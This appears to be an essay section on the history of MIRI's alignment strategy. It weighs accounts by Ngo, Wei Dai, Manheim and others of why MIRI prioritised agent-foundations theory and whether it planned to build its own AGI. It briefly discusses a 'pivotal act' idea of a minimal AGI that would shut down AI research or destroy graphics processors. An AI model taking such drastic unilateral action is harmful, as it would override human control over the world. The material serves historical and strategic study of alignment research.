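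Taylor remembered conversations at MIRI about what the limited system might do, such as melting all the world's graphics processors. When she suggested that an AI could make billions of dollars instead, she was told that this was far too small to help. She did not claim to know to what extent MIRI expected to build the system itself. The participant who had been in contact with MIRI's researchers for ten years objected that many people describe what a safe AGI project should do without planning to run one.

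In a 2017 passage on the mindset that an AGI project would need, Yudkowsky wrote that getting it right "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". This agrees with his doubts in 2013 about helping an arbitrary AGI project. It shows that he expected the theory to have its effect through people who already understood it, but not that MIRI intended to own the project.

Another recollection suggests how generality and design could fit together. A researcher who discovered the field around 2011 remembered believing that nobody could stop AI research from accelerating. The task was therefore to prepare the ideas for a kind of function that would take an AI field close to AGI as input and output a minimal AGI that could shut down AI research. Looking back, the researcher thought the idea had many serious flaws and did not know why it had seemed right.

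The notation that Rice and Manheim used makes the structure clearer. Let $F$ stand for the state of the field when AGI is near, and let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict the system $x$ well enough. The task is then

$$\forall F\;\exists x\;P(x)$$

where $x$ must be something people can build with the knowledge and tools in $F$. The theory has to cope with any methods the field might have by then, but needs to yield only one safe machine in each case. That is more than designing one machine today, and much less than making every possible machine safe. If Soares thought in this way, he could honestly promise results that were useful regardless of architecture and still offer little to a company that kept its opaque network. No text from 2014 or 2015 sets the idea out like this, however, so it remains a possible reading that rests on one person's memory.

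Wei Dai also argued that the plan was unsound even if alignment was technically easy, because a small team working fast and in secret could not be sure it had found every hidden problem. A careful team would therefore never switch the machine on, which made the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would be reckless. He compared the problem to cryptography, where people have broken systems with published security proofs because the proofs made false assumptions about what an attacker could do.

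One participant replied that the plan's supporters had always thought it was very bad but that every alternative was worse. Wei Dai preferred to delay AI while increasing the number of exceptionally intelligent people, but the participant expected such people to speed up dangerous research as much as safety research. The exchange affects how much theory is worth under the design rationale. If no responsible team could ever use the finished design, $t$ is close to zero however good the mathematics is, unless the theory also helps someone building another kind of machine.

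### Ngo's account

In August 2026 Richard Ngo briefly described MIRI's reasoning in *What just happened?*, a long criticism of the leading AI companies. His sense is that MIRI and Christiano both implicitly valued understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AGI from scratch. As he understands it, MIRI also thought that people probably could not align AGI built by scaling up known methods, and used this to justify trying to build its own.

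Ngo supports his view of Christiano with "Prosaic AI alignment". There, Christiano discussed an objection he attributed to researchers "especially at MIRI", that the most likely way to get an aligned AI is to first understand intelligence much more deeply. Ngo infers that Christiano overlooked the possibility of using that understanding to align an ordinary neural network. But Ngo admits in a footnote that the objection as Christiano worded it is consistent with this possibility, so the wording can't show that MIRI's researchers had overlooked it.

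Soares's 2015 example of probability theory and neural networks also suggests that they hadn't, because in that example the theory clarifies networks that people had built without it. Ngo may still be right about what MIRI *mainly* hoped for, since Soares wrote in 2016 that its theory was mostly meant to lead the field towards designs that people could align.

Ngo cites a comment by Wei Dai on an earlier post as evidence that MIRI planned to build AGI. Wei Dai had claimed there that any extra money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build a self-improving Friendly AI. When Ngo asked for a source, Wei Dai pointed to MIRI's plan from about 2013, which he could not remember or find MIRI clearly retracting. He added that Taylor had told him after 2016 that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo suspected that Wei Dai was overstating the case.

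Ngo and Wei Dai are not independent sources for the years after 2013, because both rely heavily on one former employee's memory, which Wei Dai partly reports at second hand. MIRI's 2018 update is much better evidence that the design rationale was still guiding research then. In it, Soares described the search for transparent new foundations for optimization.

Many alignment researchers say they choose work that will advance alignment more than it advances AI capabilities. Ngo doubts that this guided MIRI much, since Soares began in 2015 by asking what people could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, and Yudkowsky's spokeswoman in the 2018 dialogue refuses to link her research directly to its applications. Ngo thinks that arguments from consequences became more important as effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, gained influence in the field.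 He distrusts such arguments as open to rationalization, because the future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their favourite project is valuable.

Paradigm-independence is an argument of this kind, since it recommends theory for its usefulness across many possible futures. In Ngo's view, it is the sort of reason a defender might think of later. But his claim about MIRI is too strong. At least on paper, MIRI chose the topics in its 2014 agenda partly for their specific value to alignment, so a project's expected consequences did affect its selection. Usefulness across architectures was not among the agenda's four criteria, which makes Ngo's suspicion more plausible for paradigm-independence than for the criterion he discusses.

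### Not knowing what would work

David Manheim, who had surveyed the case for highly reliable agent design with Issa Rice in 2022, rejected another writer's claim that MIRI planned to build a particular type of machine, "principled glass-box agents" (agents whose workings people can read), from Bayesian decision theory. He called this "not just misleading, but wrong". He compared MIRI's researchers to a student who takes high-school physics because she wants to build rockets one day, and who knows she must learn much more before she tries to build anything.

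Manheim wrote that MIRI's researchers did not think glass-box agents or Bayesian decision theory would necessarily work, "and they didn't know what would". They gave up largely because clearing up their confusion took so long. As language models developed, they stopped believing that anyone could build reliable systems in time.

MIRI made "deconfusion" a central term only in 2018, but the idea appears in earlier texts, such as Soares's replies to readers of the agenda. Wanting to reduce confusion also explains why MIRI liked small, precise puzzles and why the success of deep learning changed its theoretical work so little. The second point is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers can remain confused about agency however well neural networks perform. Deep learning's success could therefore never have counted against this reason.

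Manheim and Wei Dai could both be mostly right, since the student in the comparison does want to build rockets. Ngo thought it crucial that MIRI's plan began with solving the theory, because researchers who succeeded would understand agency better and could then reconsider the rest of the plan. A group may plan to build something eventually, spend all its time on basic questions, and remember only those questions ten years later.

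Manheim's last remark blurs a distinction that affects the argument for paradigm-independence. Not knowing which kind of AI people will *build* first is different from not knowing which kind they could make *safe*. Premise 1 concerns the first kind of ignorance, which evidence from AlphaGo or GPT-4 reduces. Manheim was describing the second, which can remain complete even when everyone knows what AGI will look like. That is a good reason to study the basics, but it gives no reason to expect the results to apply to whatever kind of AI is built.

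MIRI's researchers also thought they knew more about safety than his wording suggests. In 2016 they were already fairly pessimistic about aligning AI built with the machine-learning methods of the day, and they could hold that view without knowing which design would work.

### Contributors who disagree about the theory

Some early contributors to the theory no longer defend it as preparation for AGI. One of them wrote in the discussion of Ngo's posts that he had found the main result on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other's code. He doesn't think agent foundations has much connection with aligning the AI systems people are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo lists the same result among the deep insights of the period, though he admits that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious.

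The contributor's modest view fits the theorem, which applies only to agents that read source code and search for proofs. His enjoyment of the subject also raises the possibility that taste decided MIRI's projects. A former research associate recalled joining the institute hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, and being overwhelmed by emails about saving the world. Taylor also said she preferred theoretical work. None of them was responsible for MIRI's agenda, so their preferences can better explain why certain people came to MIRI than why it chose the problems it did. But mathematicians who enjoy a problem have little need for an argument about unknown architectures to keep working on it.

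Ngo moved in the opposite direction. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years before writing his retrospective. One reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and that any such theory would need absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Another reader argued that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. A third answered that James Watt's separate condenser depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat. But Black was an experimenter, so the example supports doing science early more than it supports doing theory without a machine to examine.

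The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, questioned whether Ngo could recognize progress at all. He thought that trying to use an idea is a good way to find out whether it is real, and that people who judge research by argument alone are prone to intellectual fads. Ngo answered that other scientists often take decades to recognize a breakthrough. That is true of some breakthroughs, but it doesn't help anyone tell a neglected breakthrough from a mistake, and decades is too long to wait for people who expect AGI within a few years.

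Another objection to the generality claim is that an insight that applies to every architecture may also help people make every architecture more capable. One reader suggested that expected-utility theory had plausibly sped up reinforcement learning by giving "reward" a clear meaning. Ngo believes that agent foundations helps alignment much more than capabilities, but conceded that he had not yet turned this intuition into an argument. MIRI had worried about the same danger when it kept much of its later research private. In the comparison between theory and specific work, $t$ should therefore be the value of theory minus any harm it does by bringing AGI closer, and a more general theory could increase both the value and the harm.

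### Which accounts can be true together

The rival explanations differ in how much support they have from before 2019:

| Reason for putting theory first | Evidence from before 2019 | Evidence from 2022 or later | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness under any architecture | Soares's essay of 2015; Taylor's answer in the Q&A of 2016 | The defender's reply of 2023; Cannell's concession | Bensinger's agreement that MIRI had lost a bet |
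| Low expectations of neural networks | Yudkowsky's blog posts; Soares's replies on the agenda | Bensinger's reply; the Fridman podcast | Continued work on theory after expectations rose |
| Building an AI that people can align | Mission statements; the conversation of 2013; the update of 2018 | Wei Dai, Taylor and Ngo | Logical induction, which requires so little of the machine |
| Clearing up basic confusions | Soares's replies on the agenda; the texts of autumn 2018 | Manheim's reply | The search for an alternative to gradient descent |

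Bensinger said that MIRI both expected little of neural networks and planned to build something else, and these are easily compatible. The plan is also compatible with deconfusion if the theorists meant to understand agency first and build later. The plan conflicts with deconfusion only if Manheim meant that the theorists had no preference among designs, which the documents contradict.

Deconfusion and generality are the easiest reasons to mistake for each other because they support nearly the same research, but they differ in what counts as success. Suppose theorists work out exactly what it means for an agent to consider an action it will not take, and the answer doesn't help anyone working with a trained network. They would have removed a confusion without producing something useful under every architecture. The defender of 2023 conflated the two by using texts about confusion to support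 a claim about architecture.

MIRI could have believed that its theory applied to any architecture and still have put it first partly because it expected little from work on the neural networks of the day. Soares gave both reasons, one in his essay and the other in his replies to readers of the agenda. If both reasons applied, MIRI was betting that research on those networks would have little value, and it could lose that bet even if every theorem applied to neural networks.

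The two claims that are hardest to reconcile are that the theory would apply to any architecture and that the plan was to build an AI. They are compatible if "any architecture" means any starting point from which careful builders might produce one safe machine, but not if it means that the theory would make any already built machine safe, since Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2013 that he had little hope of doing that.
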